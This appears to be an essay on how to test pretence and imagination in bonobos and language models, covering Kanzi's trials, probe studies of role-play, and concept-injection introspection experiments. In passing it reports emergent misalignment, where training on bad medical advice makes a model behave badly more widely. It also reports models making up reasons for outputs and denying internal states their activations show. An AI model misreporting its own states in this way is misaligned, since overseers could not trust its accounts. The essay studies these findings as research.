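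*Chimps engage with pretend objects* (Why Evolution Is True, 2026) gives the counts for all three experiments, which match the percentages in *The Bonobo Who Can Pretend* (ScienceBlog). The last column shows how often an ape would do at least as well by guessing.

| What the experimenter did | What Kanzi chose | By guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Pretended to pour juice into two empty cups, then to pour one back into the jug | The cup still "full", 34 of 50 times (68%) | 0.8% |
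| Pretended to pour juice into an empty cup next to a cup of real juice | The real juice, 14 of 18 times (78%) | 1.5% |
| Pretended to put a grape in each of two jars, then to empty one | The jar still holding a "grape", 31 of 45 times (69%) | 0.8% |

For the first experiment, the calculation adds up the chances of getting 34, 35 and so on up to 50 right, when each choice is like a coin toss:

P(34 or more) = [C(50,34) + C(50,35) + … + C(50,50)] / 2⁵⁰ ≈ 0.0077

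C(50,34) is the number of ways to pick which 34 of the 50 trials are correct. The probability is about 1 in 130, or 1 in 65 if we also count equally lopsided results in the wrong direction. This assumes the trials are independent and the correct side varied unpredictably. The grape result would be about as rare by chance, so luck is a poor explanation for the two together.

Kanzi was much less reliable than the children, though. He scored about 99 percent on the real-juice trials in between, so he wasn't generally inattentive. But only those trials earned him a reward, so he may have tried harder on them.

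The second experiment tested whether Kanzi thought the pretend pouring produced real juice, which Leslie's cup scene did not test. If he had thought so, he should have liked both cups equally. He usually chose the one with real juice, so he probably wasn't just mistaken about what the empty cups contained.

### The cup that nobody emptied

The biologist Daniel Povinelli doubts that the study shows what Kanzi understood. In Scientific American's *Do apes have an imagination?*, he suggests that Kanzi may just have recognised that the researcher hadn't touched one of the cups. The psychologist Juan Carlos Gómez offers a related explanation in Science Media Centre Spain's *Bonobo Kanzi shows that the ability to imagine is not unique* (2026). Kanzi had learned to point to containers with something in them. Faced with two that looked empty, he may have ruled out the one he had seen turned over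 and tried the other, in case it held something he couldn't see.

The controls rule out several explanations for Kanzi's choices, but not that he avoided the cup handled last or chose by elimination. Animals are often drawn to whatever a person handled last, which would have led Kanzi to the wrong cup, but an ape who avoided that cup would have scored well. Kanzi got no rewards on pretend trials, so he didn't learn the answer during them, but he could have brought a habit of elimination from his training. In the second experiment he could see real juice, so he didn't need to eliminate anything. The grape experiment had the same structure as the first, and the correct jar was again the one nobody had emptied.

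A better trial would treat every cup the same way, whatever the right answer is. For example, with three cups, A, B and C, the experimenter could perform the same three pretend actions in every trial but change their order.

| Order of actions | Where the "juice" is |
|---|---|
| Fill A from the jug, tip A into B, tip A into C | B, because A was empty by the time it reached C |
| Tip A into B, fill A from the jug, tip A into C | C, because A was still empty when it reached B |
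| Tip A into B, tip A into C, fill A from the jug | A |

Every cup is touched. An ape who ruled out the tipped cup, A, would have to guess between B and C, so he would be right a third of the time overall, no better than chance. An ape who chose the last cup to receive anything would always be wrong in the first order and right in the other two, so the researchers should report each order separately. They should first run the sequence with real juice, so that the ape sees that tipping an empty cup adds nothing. The person who asks the question shouldn't know the answer, because a glance could give it away.

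*Mental representation of the locations and identities of multiple hidden agents* describes an earlier test that Kanzi passed, in which researchers used three barriers instead of two so that he couldn't find a hidden person or object by elimination. He died in March 2025, so another ape would have to take the new test. A failure would be hard to interpret because the ape has to remember more steps, but a success would be hard to explain unless the ape had kept some record of where the pretend juice was.

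Even that might not satisfy Michael Tomasello, a psychologist at Duke University. *Can apes play pretend?* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports his view that picturing juice going into a cup is different from keeping up the pretence that the juice is real. He would want to see Kanzi the bonobo pretend to pour something himself. Paul Harris, a psychologist at Harvard, notes in Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend* that two-year-olds routinely start pretending on their own, for instance by drinking from empty cups. The distinction is a good one, but Tomasello's test would be far too easy for a language model, which will write "I pour you some tea" whenever a user asks.

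### Why the original doesn't work on a language model

A model that answers Leslie's question correctly may only be repeating an answer from its training data. Psychologists and philosophers have discussed the tea party for decades, and popular websites describe it. Futility Closet's *Pretending the Truth* (2020), for example, gives the set-up, the question and the children's answers. Changing tea to lemonade wouldn't help much, because the pattern would be the same.

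The other problem is that text removes the conflict that made the task interesting. The children could see two empty cups while they heard about juice. In a written version, the model reads both that the cups are empty and that someone pretends to fill them, and the word "pretends" marks the second as pretence. A simple program could separate the two by listing sentences that contain "pretend" apart from the rest.

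In real play, people often don't announce that they are pretending. In one of Leslie's examples, a mother hands her child a banana and says that the telephone is ringing. The child has to infer that she is pretending, rather than confused about bananas or teaching a new meaning of "telephone". A test should therefore leave the model to infer some of the pretence itself, and give it a source of facts separate from the game.

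### Dragon eggs in the storeroom

Suppose a model manages a storeroom's stock list. It can book deliveries and open a file that records the contents of each crate. The file lists a red, a blue and a green crate, all empty. While waiting for a van, the user writes that the red crate contains dragon eggs, which turn whatever they touch to glass. The user then tips the red crate into the blue one, and then the red crate into the green one. These are the actions from the three-cup trial, so the tester can reorder them to change where the eggs end up without changing the vocabulary.

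| Measure | Question | Right answer | Telling mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the game | Where should the mother dragon look? | In the blue crate | "The green one", the last crate the user mentioned |
| Following the game | What if I drop the red crate? | It shatters | "Nothing, it's empty", which forgets that the eggs touched it |
| Keeping facts apart | How many crates are free for this afternoon's delivery? | Three | "Two", because the eggs are in one |
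| Leaving and returning | After ten minutes of real work: where were we with the eggs? | They were in the blue crate | "There are no eggs", or eggs in a different crate |

The tester should ask each question in a separate copy of the session, so that one answer can't give away the next. Factual questions and questions about the game also need separate scores, because a model can get all of either kind right without pretending. It can answer every factual question correctly by refusing to play and repeating that the crates are empty, or follow the game perfectly by treating everything in the prompt as true.

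Dragon eggs make the factual question fairly easy, since the model knows that there are no dragons. In a harder version, the user says that forty lamps have just arrived, puts them in the red crate and tips the crates as before. Two crates are then free, even though the file has not been updated. In other sessions, the user first suggests playing shops and then writes the same sentences about lamps, so all three crates are still free. Only the opening line differs, so a model can't pass both versions by always trusting the file, which is out of date in the first, or by always trusting the user, who is pretending in the second. Like the choice between real and pretend juice given to Kanzi, this tests whether the model can tell pretence from reality.

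The tester also needs sessions without a game, to find out how often the model miscounts crates anyway. If it miscounts in 12 percent of sessions with pretend lamps and 2 percent of sessions without a game, the pretence accounts for about 10 percentage points of the error rate. The tester should check the model's actions as well as its answers, since it could answer "three" and then book space for only two crates' worth of goods.

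Resuming the game after a break tests whether the model still connects the pretence to real objects, as well as whether it remembers the story. Leslie stresses that a pretence attaches to a particular real thing, such as this banana rather than bananas in general. Suppose the user mentions during the break that the blue crate has really been moved to another building. When the game resumes, the model should treat the pretend eggs as having moved with the crate, or at least ask whether they did. If it still places them in the storeroom, it has remembered the story but lost the connection to the real crate.

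Keeping track of three crates will be easy for the best current models, and they can use their reasoning tokens to write down where the eggs are. Longer games with several players would be harder. Success would be good evidence that a model behaves as quarantining requires, though Chasid's theory implies that a system that only keeps careful records might do just as well.

### What happens to the facts during role-play

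Researchers have looked for something like quarantining in the activations of models asked to pretend to be someone. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had two open-weight models play fifteen historical characters, including Charles Darwin. The researchers collected false statements that each character would have accepted, such as the claim that light travels through an invisible "aether", and false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

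The researchers used truth probes to see how the models represented these statements. A truth probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations and predicts whether a statement is true. They scaled the probe's output so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They also inserted a false claim as the model's own reply, responded that many experts disagreed, and recorded whether the model stood by the claim. Finally, they asked questions whose answers depended on the claim.

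When instructed to play a character, the larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, identified itself as the character every time, but its representation of what was true hardly changed. The table shows the results for the same model when the researchers used further training instead of instructions.

| Training | Shift towards "true" | Stood by false claims | Reasoned from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 sample answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
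| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Harmful advice (comparison) | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The deeper method trained the model on a written description of the character's outlook and then on accounts of itself in character. The comparison case is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on something narrow, here bad medical advice, makes it behave badly much more widely. Emergent misalignment isn't pretence, and this case involved different false claims, such as denials of historical atrocities. But it shows that the probes could detect a large shift, so the small shift in the first row is less likely to be due to a fault in the probes.

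The 14 percent is harder to interpret. Models often back down when questioned, and the same models defended only 65 percent of claims that were both true and acceptable to the character. They defended less than 1 percent of false claims the character would have rejected, so the character made some difference. More importantly, a good actor playing Darwin should defend the aether on stage. A model that withdraws the claim may not believe it, or may not be very good at staying in the scene. Sturgeon and colleagues found that models often withdrew the claim while still speaking as the character, which suggests that they hadn't just dropped the role.

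The same problem affects the most striking evidence of a leak. After deeper character training, Llama denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than before, but it was still under instructions to stay in character, and a Victorian ought to deny knowing about DNA. The probes give better evidence of an underlying change, because the model's activations also represented those truths as less true. Only answers given after the role-play had ended would show whether quarantining had failed.

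Truth probes may track how plausible or coherent a statement is, rather than whether the model takes it to be true, as Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge. In their study, probe scores had a real but loose connection to the models' behaviour. The models defended about 27 percent of statements with fairly high scores and 7 percent of those with fairly low ones.

Long conversations may have stronger effects than a short instruction. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that information a model represented as factual at the start of a conversation could later be represented as non-factual, and vice versa. The changes mainly affected information relevant to the conversation, while general knowledge usually stayed the same. The researchers think this may happen because the model takes on a role the conversation suggests.

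This conflicts less with the results for short instructions than it appears to. A model has to track what is true in a story to continue it, and a probe may pick up that record when the conversation is long enough. Such a flip is compatible with good quarantining as long as the model also keeps a record of the real facts. The finding does affect which questions are worth asking. A correct answer that Rome is the capital of Italy, given halfway through the dragon game, shows very little because the game has nothing to do with Italy, so it is much better to ask about the number of free crates.

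Made-up statements can also make a model stop accepting true ones, without convincing it of anything. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) gave 21 open models statements from familiar fiction, such as that Bikini Bottom, the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob, is in the Pacific Ocean. They also invented statements about places that appear nowhere else, such as a city called Norminsk. They put 100 statements of one kind before a true one, such as that Surat is in India, and asked whether the true one was correct. After the invented statements, models often stopped accepting more than half of the truths they had accepted before. The effect was generally smaller with familiar fiction.

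These models had come to doubt real places, which is different from believing in Norminsk. They may have taken a page of nonsense as a sign that the questions weren't straightforward. In another part of the study, the team relabelled the fictional or invented statements as true and retrained a probe. Only the probe changed, so the result shows how the model's representations of these statements are arranged, not whether its judgements would change. The storeroom test should therefore vary the premise, because a model might cope well with dragons, which appear often in its training text, and less well with a creature the tester made up.

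### Whether a model has beliefs to set pretence against

All of this assumes that the model really takes some things to be true. If it has no beliefs, its answers as Darwin and its ordinary answers are just two kinds of text, and neither is pretence. Some researchers think that models always play a character that suits the context, which would make the helpful assistant one more role. Leaving the game would then mean switching to another character.

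In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that language models represent the world internally. In one of their examples, a model learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves. Researchers could read the state of each square from its activations with an error rate of 1.7 percent, and when they altered that information, the model changed its moves to match. But to count as a belief, a representation also has to guide behavior, and Goldstein and Levinstein consider it an open question whether anything in a language model does this reliably enough.

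Their main worry is that a small change in wording can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to attribute one set of beliefs to it. They suggest two possible replies. Each session might be a separate agent with its own beliefs, or a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might produce the varied behaviour, so that what the model says differs from what it believes.

Pretence bears on both replies. Actors also say contradictory things in different plays, but nobody concludes that they have no beliefs, because they give consistent answers offstage. If a model's answers vary with the role but return to the same facts whenever the role ends, some of its apparent instability is just acting. However, if each session is a separate agent, as the first reply holds, a session that stays in character throughout provides no offstage answers. A tester couldn't tell whether that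 agent was pretending to be Darwin or sincerely believed in the aether. So the test has to include ending the role within a single session.

Testers can also look at what makes a model change its answer. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a state counts as a belief only if its owner can revise it in response to strong evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models can do this within a session. A pretend premise doesn't have to change in response to evidence. A child at a pretend tea party who sees that the cup is empty goes on playing, because only the players can decide that the tea has gone.

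The storeroom test can use this difference. After the user has moved the lamps or the eggs, the model receives a photograph of the blue crate, open and empty. If the user had reported a real delivery of lamps, the model should now doubt that the lamps are in the crate. If the user was playing with dragon eggs, the model should continue the game as though the eggs were still there. A sceptic may call both of these records rather than beliefs, but a model that passed would still revise one kind in response to evidence and the other only when the players changed it.

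## Evidence from internal activations and from self-reports

The storeroom test relies mostly on what a model writes and does, but people often imagine things without showing it. Someone copying out an address may be picturing a beach, and to find out we would have to scan their brain or ask them. Researchers have tried the equivalent of both with language models. They have looked for a concept in a model's activations while it writes about something else, and have asked models about their internal states and checked whether the answers depend on those states.

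### Thinking about aquariums while writing something else

The best-known experiment of the first kind is in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey told Claude models to write out a given sentence and, while writing, either to think about something unrelated, such as aquariums, or not to think about it.

To see whether the model was representing aquariums, Lindsey needed to know what that looks like in its activations. The activations for one token at one layer are a list of thousands of numbers. Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about aquariums" and recorded this list just before the reply began. Much of it has nothing to do with aquariums and reflects, for example, that the prompt is in English and that a reply is due. Lindsey therefore recorded the same list for many other words and subtracted their average:

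aquarium direction = activations for "aquariums" − average activations for other words

The result is a direction in the space of possible activations. To measure how strongly the model represents aquariums at some later token, Lindsey compared the activations there, *a*, with the aquarium direction, *v*:

similarity = (a · v) / (|a| |v|)

The top part multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results. Dividing by the lengths of the two arrows makes the similarity depend only on their directions. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If each list had only two numbers and the aquarium direction were (3, 4), activations of (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96, and activations of (4, −3) would score 0.

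The models represented aquariums most strongly when Lindsey told them to think about aquariums. When they were told not to, the representation was weaker but, in most models, still above the baseline, which Lindsey calculated from the directions of unrelated words. Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums worked about as well as a direct instruction. In newer models such as Claude Opus 4.1, the representation faded to the baseline by the last layer, so it had practically no effect on the words the model wrote. In older models it lasted through the last layer, as if the model were about to say "aquariums".

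The model represents aquariums while writing an unrelated sentence, which looks a lot like imagining at will, but it could also simply be carrying forward the word "aquariums" from the prompt.

### Separating control from mention

In 1987, the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked people not to think about a white bear, and showed that trying not to think of something can make it harder to ignore. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) looked for a similar effect in three small open-weight models. Each prompt asked for a description, such as of an arctic environment, and some also told the model to include a white bear or not to mention one. A probe then estimated from the activations whether the concept was present.

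The table gives the probe's average scores for Llama 3.1 8B across 17 concepts, on a scale from 0 to 1. Layer 0 is the input to the network, before any layer has processed the words.

| Layer | Concept absent from the prompt | "Do not mention it" | "Include it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 32 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

Forbidding a concept made it slightly less recoverable than asking for it, but far more recoverable than not mentioning it. Most of the second difference comes from the word itself. The probe read the activations at the words that name the concept, and it already scored 0.80 for both instructions at layer 0, before the model had processed those words. In another condition, the prompt described the forbidden concept instead of naming it, for example as a large white mammal living in arctic regions. Llama's average score was then 0.55,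 compared with 0.14 when the concept was absent and 0.77 when the prompt asked for it. But a description also brings up the subject, so this condition doesn't remove the effect of mention.

Ramnauth and Scassellati also report that forbidden concepts leaked into what the models wrote. When the prompt forbade a concept, the text was slightly closer in meaning to that concept than when nothing was forbidden (0.285 against 0.273). But the text was even closer to the same concept (0.297) when the prompt instead forbade something unrelated, such as flowers. The increase may therefore have little to do with forbidding that particular concept.

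To test whether a model can control its activations at will, and isn't just reacting to the mention of a word, every prompt should contain the word and only the instruction should change. Lindsey's two main prompts both contain "aquariums". Mention alone may explain why "don't think" exceeds the baseline, but it can't explain the difference between "think" and "don't think". Lindsey also tried positive and negative statements that gave no instruction, such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums". The difference between these was much smaller or absent, so the models were responding to the instruction and not just to a "don't" near the word.

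A harder version of the test would name three things in every prompt, such as aquariums, volcanoes and bagpipes, with instructions for the model to think about one before the comma in the sentence and another after it. If the representation switched at the comma, the mere mention of the words could not explain the switch, because all three would have been in the context throughout.

The results show some control over what the model represents, which is one of the marks of a skill in Kind's theory. Lindsey suggests a fairly simple mechanism. Parts of the network carry earlier words forward all the time, and an instruction to think about a word may tag it as worth more attention. The mechanism probably developed because it helps models write about whatever a user asks for.

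Lindsey's result doesn't establish that the model was imagining aquariums. A person can keep aquariums in mind by silently repeating the word, without picturing one. Lindsey's direction also comes from a moment when the model was about to talk about aquariums, so it may partly represent readiness to talk about them. A single direction for aquariums doesn't specify whether the fish are in the tank or beside it, so it isn't evidence that the model built a scene.

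To test for imagery, a tester would do better to use directions that come from pictures. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, made a picture direction and a text direction for each of 150 concepts in Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model that takes in text and images. The picture direction was closest to the text direction for the same concept in only 4 percent of cases at layer 13 of 62, and in 67 percent at layer 53. A model's text direction for aquariums could therefore be strongly active while its picture direction is only weakly active. If an instruction to picture an aquarium raised the picture direction more than an instruction to think about the word did, that would be better evidence of imagery. The tester would still have to change the activations to find out whether the model uses them.

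### Asking the maker

We usually judge whether people have used their imagination without examining their brains. Kind suggests that we know this partly from what they tell us about how they worked, and not just from what they produce. We may therefore be unable to judge whether a machine is creative until machines can explain how they arrived at their output.

Langland-Hassan replies that this holds machines to a higher standard than artists, who often say they have no idea where their best work came from. That is a good reason not to require an explanation. But Kind's point is partly about evidence, and when an artist does give an explanation, it can still be evidence.

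When Langland-Hassan asked GPT-4 why it had written its poem about AI and creativity the way it did, it produced a long numbered list of decisions. According to the list, it had chosen slightly formal language to give the subject weight and an ABAB rhyme scheme for unity and balance, but the poem rhymes AABB.

The mistake is striking because GPT-4 could have avoided it by checking the line endings of the poem, which was still in its context. A correct answer would have shown that it could read a rhyme scheme, but not that it remembered choosing one. The claim about formal language is worse as evidence because nobody can check it against the poem. The language is formal, but that doesn't show why GPT-4 wrote it that way.

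Psychologists have found since the 1970s that people, too, often invent explanations for their own behaviour and sincerely believe them. So an account of how something was made is useful only if there is some reason to think the account would have been different had the process been different.

### Vividness questionnaires for models

A model can also fill in the vividness questionnaires that psychologists give to people. *Internal World Models as Imagination Networks in Cognitive Agents* (Ranjan and Odegaard, 2025) compared six open-weight models from the Gemma and Llama families with 2,743 people in Florida, Poland and London. The actual number of people was probably smaller, because 334 students in Florida filled in both questionnaires and seem to have been counted twice.

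The main questionnaire is a longer version of the one McCarty and Morales used. It has 32 items, four for each of eight scenes. One item asks people to picture a rainbow appearing in a scene with a rising sun. Ratings run from 1 to 5, so totals run from 32 to 160. Each model answered as 200 invented characters, each under five conditions. In four conditions, the prompt described how well the character could form mental images, and in the fifth it didn't.

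The models' average total was 43.2 when the prompt described aphantasia, 107.8 when it described "typical" imagery, and 141.3 when it described images almost as vivid as real sight. Without any description, it was 114.6. The models gave the ratings that each description implied, as an actor could after reading it. This shows that they understood what aphantasia is, but it isn't evidence of how vivid their own images are, or whether they have any.

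Ranjan and Odegaard were more interested in how the ratings were correlated. Two items, such as the rainbow and the sun, are connected if people who picture one vividly also tend to picture the other vividly, even after accounting for their other ratings. An algorithm then looked for clusters of closely connected items. The human samples had four to six clusters, which reflected the scenes in the questionnaire. When the models rated each item separately, five of the six models had only one cluster. Ranjan and Odegaard conclude that internal models of the world are organised differently in people and language models.

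The method could have produced much of this difference. People answer the whole questionnaire in one go, but in this condition the models saw each item without the others. Only the description in the prompt linked one character's 32 answers, and it pushed every rating in the same direction. In an extreme case, half the characters would answer 1 to everything and the other half would answer 5. Every item would then rise and fall with every other, so the items couldn't be divided into clusters. Ranjan and Odegaard selected answers so that the models' totals would be spread out like people's, but this can't add differences between scenes that were never in the ratings.

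In a second condition, the models could see their earlier answers, which is closer to what people do. Four of the six models then had four or five clusters on this questionnaire. One Gemma model's clusters agreed with those of a Polish sample at 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The Florida sample agreed with another Polish sample at 0.29.

The other questionnaire, which also covers sounds, smells and other sensations, showed a clearer difference between people and models. The Florida and London samples agreed at 0.87, while five of the six models still had a single cluster when they could see their earlier answers. So the method may not fully explain the difference.

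Clusters of similar ratings are weak evidence of imagery. A person who wants to be consistent may give similar ratings to all four items about one scene, and a model that can see its last answer may do the same. Even in people, vividness ratings did not predict success on the letter puzzles, so matching human ratings exactly would not show that a model can use an image.

### When a report counts as introspection

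A better approach is to change something inside the model and see whether its report changes too. Lindsey sets out four criteria a report must meet to show introspective awareness. The table applies them to a model that reports picturing a lighthouse.

| Criterion | Requirement | How the report could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The report is true | Nothing in the activations concerns a lighthouse |
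| Grounding | A different internal state would have led to a different report | The model would have reported a lighthouse anyway |
| Internality | The state affects the report from inside, not through text the model has written | The model read "lighthouse" in its own reasoning tokens |
| Metacognitive representation | The model represents the fact that it is in this state before reporting it | The state only made the word "lighthouse" more likely |

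GPT-4's claim about its rhyme scheme fails the first criterion. A report can also be accurate without being grounded. For example, models correctly describe themselves as neural networks, but they learned to say so in training and do so without checking their internal states.

To test the criteria, Lindsey used an intervention called concept injection. The prompt explains that a researcher can put "thoughts" into the model's activations and asks whether it detects one and what it is about. On some trials Lindsey adds the direction for a concept, such as bread, to the activations while the model processes the question and answers it:

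new activations = old activations + strength × bread direction

Lindsey knows which concept was injected, so he can check the model's answer. The model passes a trial only if it reports an injected thought, names the concept correctly, and reports the thought before mentioning the concept. The last condition matters because a model that has already written "bread" could infer from its own text that something was wrong, which would not meet the internality criterion. Asking whether there is an injected thought is also a harder test than asking what the model is thinking about, because the direction alone might make the model say "bread", but there is no obvious reason it would make the model say "yes".

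Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from August 2025, passed about 20 percent of trials at the best injection layer and strength, and reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. Injection didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. It also did about as well when the prompt invited it to talk about any concept it chose if it detected nothing, so it wasn't claiming to detect a thought just so that it could mention the injected concept.

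The model failed most of the time, though. In one failure, after an injection of "ocean", it denied detecting a thought but added that the ocean was calm. When it succeeded, it often gave details that nobody could check. After an injection of "constellations", it described "Orion and the Big Dipper appearing vividly" in its processing. The experiment confirms that a representation of constellations was present, but provides no evidence that anything appeared vividly or that the model represented those two constellations before it wrote their names.

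Another experiment by Lindsey showed more directly that one account can mix truth and invention. Opus 4.1 read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind, but Lindsey replaced its answer with a random word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually called it an accident. If Lindsey had injected the direction for "bread" into its activations while it was reading the sentence, the model more often claimed the word as its own and made up a reason for it. Injecting the direction after the word didn't have this effect, so the model's answer about whether it meant the word depended partly on its earlier activations. A model's account of its creative process could have the same mixture, and Kind's demand for an explanation is mostly about reasons, which the model made up here.

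### How models detect an injected thought

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced what happens during concept injection in Gemma-3-27B. Lindsey was on the team, so this is not an independent check. Certain features late in the network, which the researchers call gates, push the model to answer "no". Hundreds of thousands of earlier features each respond weakly to particular kinds of disturbance. When an injection activates enough of them, they switch off the gates, and the model can answer "yes". When the researchers set the main gates back to their usual values during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent.

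Pretraining alone doesn't give a model this mechanism. After pretraining, Gemma reported an injected thought about 40 percent of the time, whether or not there was one. In OLMo, another open model whose training stages are all public, the ability to detect injected thoughts first appeared when developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse replies. Detecting a thought and naming it depend on largely separate parts of the network.

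Training can also hide the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction that makes Gemma refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while false alarms rose only from 0 to 7.3 percent. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a Qwen model usually denied any injection even though its activations contained clear signs that it had detected one. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, reported detection rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, with hardly any more false alarms. A model's denial of an internal state can therefore be as unreliable as its claim to have one.

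Critics accept that models detect something but question what it is. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition that left the activations alone and instead stated in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, which had done well at telling injections from normal trials, often reported these prompts as injections too. Given a choice between an injection, a manipulated prompt and neither, the models could not reliably tell the first two apart. They may therefore be detecting that something is odd without detecting that it came from inside the model.

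Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that models can detect that a concept was injected without having access to which concept it was. They found that the results depend heavily on the prompt, but some evidence of introspection survives their controls. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' model did recover some of the content, though far from reliably. With nine possible concepts, its choices carried up to 1.05 bits of information, out of a possible 3.17, about which one had been injected.

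Singh and colleagues also doubt that any of these tests meets Lindsey's fourth criterion, and Lindsey agrees that the tests provide only indirect evidence for it. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number got too large, and it would be right every time without representing anything about itself.

Testing whether a model has imagery doesn't require settling this dispute. A thermometer's reading is evidence of the temperature, even though the thermometer doesn't represent the fact that it is warm. Similarly, a grounded report would be evidence of whether a model has imagery, even if the model had no concept of its own states.

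The larger problem is that detecting an injected thought is a poor stand-in for reporting an imagined scene. An injected thought stands out because it doesn't fit the context. If a user asks a model to picture a lighthouse, a representation of a lighthouse is expected, so a mechanism that detects oddities wouldn't flag it. A model could pass every injection trial and still be unable to tell whether it had pictured the lighthouse or just written about one.

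In a closer test, the tester would list four scenes and tell the model to think about one of them, without naming it, while writing an unrelated sentence. The tester records which scene the activations represent most strongly and then asks the model which one it chose. In other sessions, the tester replaces the direction for that scene with the direction for another before asking. If the model then names the replacement scene, its report depends on the representation. The model should do this without reasoning tokens, so that it can't write down its choice and read it back.

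### Thoughts that models report as sights

People can usually tell what they imagine from what they see, an ability psychologists call reality monitoring. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested this ability in six models that accept images. On each trial, the model received a picture and reported what it saw, whether there was an injected thought, and what the thought was about.

Only Gemma-3-27B clearly passed the first part of the test. In 35 percent of trials with a plain grey image, it detected and named the injected concept without also claiming to see it. When the prompt asked only for the first word that came to mind, it named the concept in 3 percent of trials, so asking about thoughts made a difference. It almost never reported a thought when no concept was injected.

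The model was much worse at distinguishing injected thoughts from what it saw. In 23 percent of trials it reported the injected concept as something it saw in the grey image, and a stronger injection raised this to 51 percent. When the image showed some other object, the success rate fell from 35 to 3 percent. The order of the questions mattered just as much, since the model never succeeded when it had to say whether there was an injected thought before saying what it saw. Macar and colleagues, who tested the same model, describe detection as fairly robust to changes of prompt, but they too found that requiring a rigid answer format suppressed it.

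The researchers also took directions made from pictures and added them to the activations for the image, about a third of the way through the language network. Gemma then reported seeing the concept in almost half of the trials and hardly ever reported a thought. With the same intervention, it mentioned the injected object in 87 percent of its one-sentence descriptions of real photographs that didn't contain it. For example, it could describe a photograph of a zebra as one of pizzas.

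This comes close to Nanay's definition of mental imagery. The activations carried the kind of information a picture produces, no matching picture caused it, and the model's answers depended on it. But the researchers inserted this information. It resembles a hallucination more than imagining, because the model did nothing to produce it and responded as if it were real. The experiment shows that the network can use picture-like information without a matching picture. It remains to be shown that the model can create such information itself when someone asks it to imagine a zebra.

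Given these results, "I can see it clearly" is also a particularly poor report. If Gemma writes it, it could mean that the photograph contains a zebra or that something in Gemma's activations resembles one. A text-only model could write the same words when neither is true.

### Why models describe imagining anyway

Language models learn from novels, memoirs, interviews with artists and forums where people compare their mental images. As Lindsey notes, this text shows them how to act like something that introspects, whether or not they do. If asked to picture a lighthouse, a model that predicts such text well will describe a mental image because that is how people respond. It will mention the beam and the smell of salt, and it may add that the image is a little blurred at the edges.

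During posttraining, developers adjust what the assistant reports about itself. Langland-Hassan found that GPT-4 firmly denied being conscious, which he attributed to guardrails its makers had added. Posttraining could similarly teach a model to say it has no mind's eye, or to talk freely about its inner pictures. Either answer would reflect the training examples and might be the same whether or not the model had imagery.

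Suppose that a model with imagery would describe a mental picture 95 percent of the time when a user asks for one, and that a model without imagery would do so 90 percent of the time. Someone who starts out thinking that the two possibilities are equally likely, and then reads a description, should become 51 percent confident that the model has imagery:

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51

Compare this with Opus 4.1 reporting and naming an injected thought. It did so in about 20 percent of the trials with an injection. Since there were no false alarms in 100 trials, the true rate of false alarms is probably below 3 percent. Someone who thought an injection as likely as not should now be at least 87 percent confident that there was one:

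0.20 / (0.20 + 0.03) ≈ 0.87

The second report is much rarer and much less eloquent, but it is better evidence because the model seldom makes that report when it is false.

To keep a model from copying human descriptions of imagining, developers could delete every such description from its training text and then see whether it produced one anyway. This would be extremely difficult because fiction is full of these descriptions. Even if the developers removed them all, the model could piece one together from the remaining text about seeing and remembering. A model that had never read about mental images might also have them but lack the words to report them.

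People also learn the words for imagining from others, so learning them that way doesn't make a self-report worthless. A child hears "picture it in your head" long before anyone explains what it means. Some people with aphantasia say they used such phrases for years, thinking they were figures of speech, until they learned that other people meant them literally. Nobody would have noticed from their descriptions alone that anything was missing.

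## Putting a test together and reading its results

A person with aphantasia can talk about mental pictures and do well on the letter puzzles, yet have no conscious imagery. Similarly, a language model could pass any single test without using imagination. Combining several kinds of evidence makes this easier to catch, but the tester has to decide beforehand what each result would mean. Otherwise, the tester may be tempted to treat every high score as proof of imagination and every low score as a fault in the test.

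### Stating the claim

*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles about tests for language models, describes the steps that such a test depends on. Researchers choose a phenomenon, set a task that should require it, score the answers, and use the scores to support a claim. If the task doesn't require the phenomenon, even a perfect score provides no evidence about it.

The tester should begin with a claim that names the sense of imagination, what is supposed to have it, and the settings. "This model has imagination" is too vague to test. A better claim is "With its reasoning turned off, this model can build up a described scene and use it to work out where things are." This claim is about constructive imagining, and it attributes the ability to the weights. A narrow claim like this would interest fewer people than a broad one, but it is easier to refute, and a tester can check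 several narrow claims about the same model.

### Writing the items

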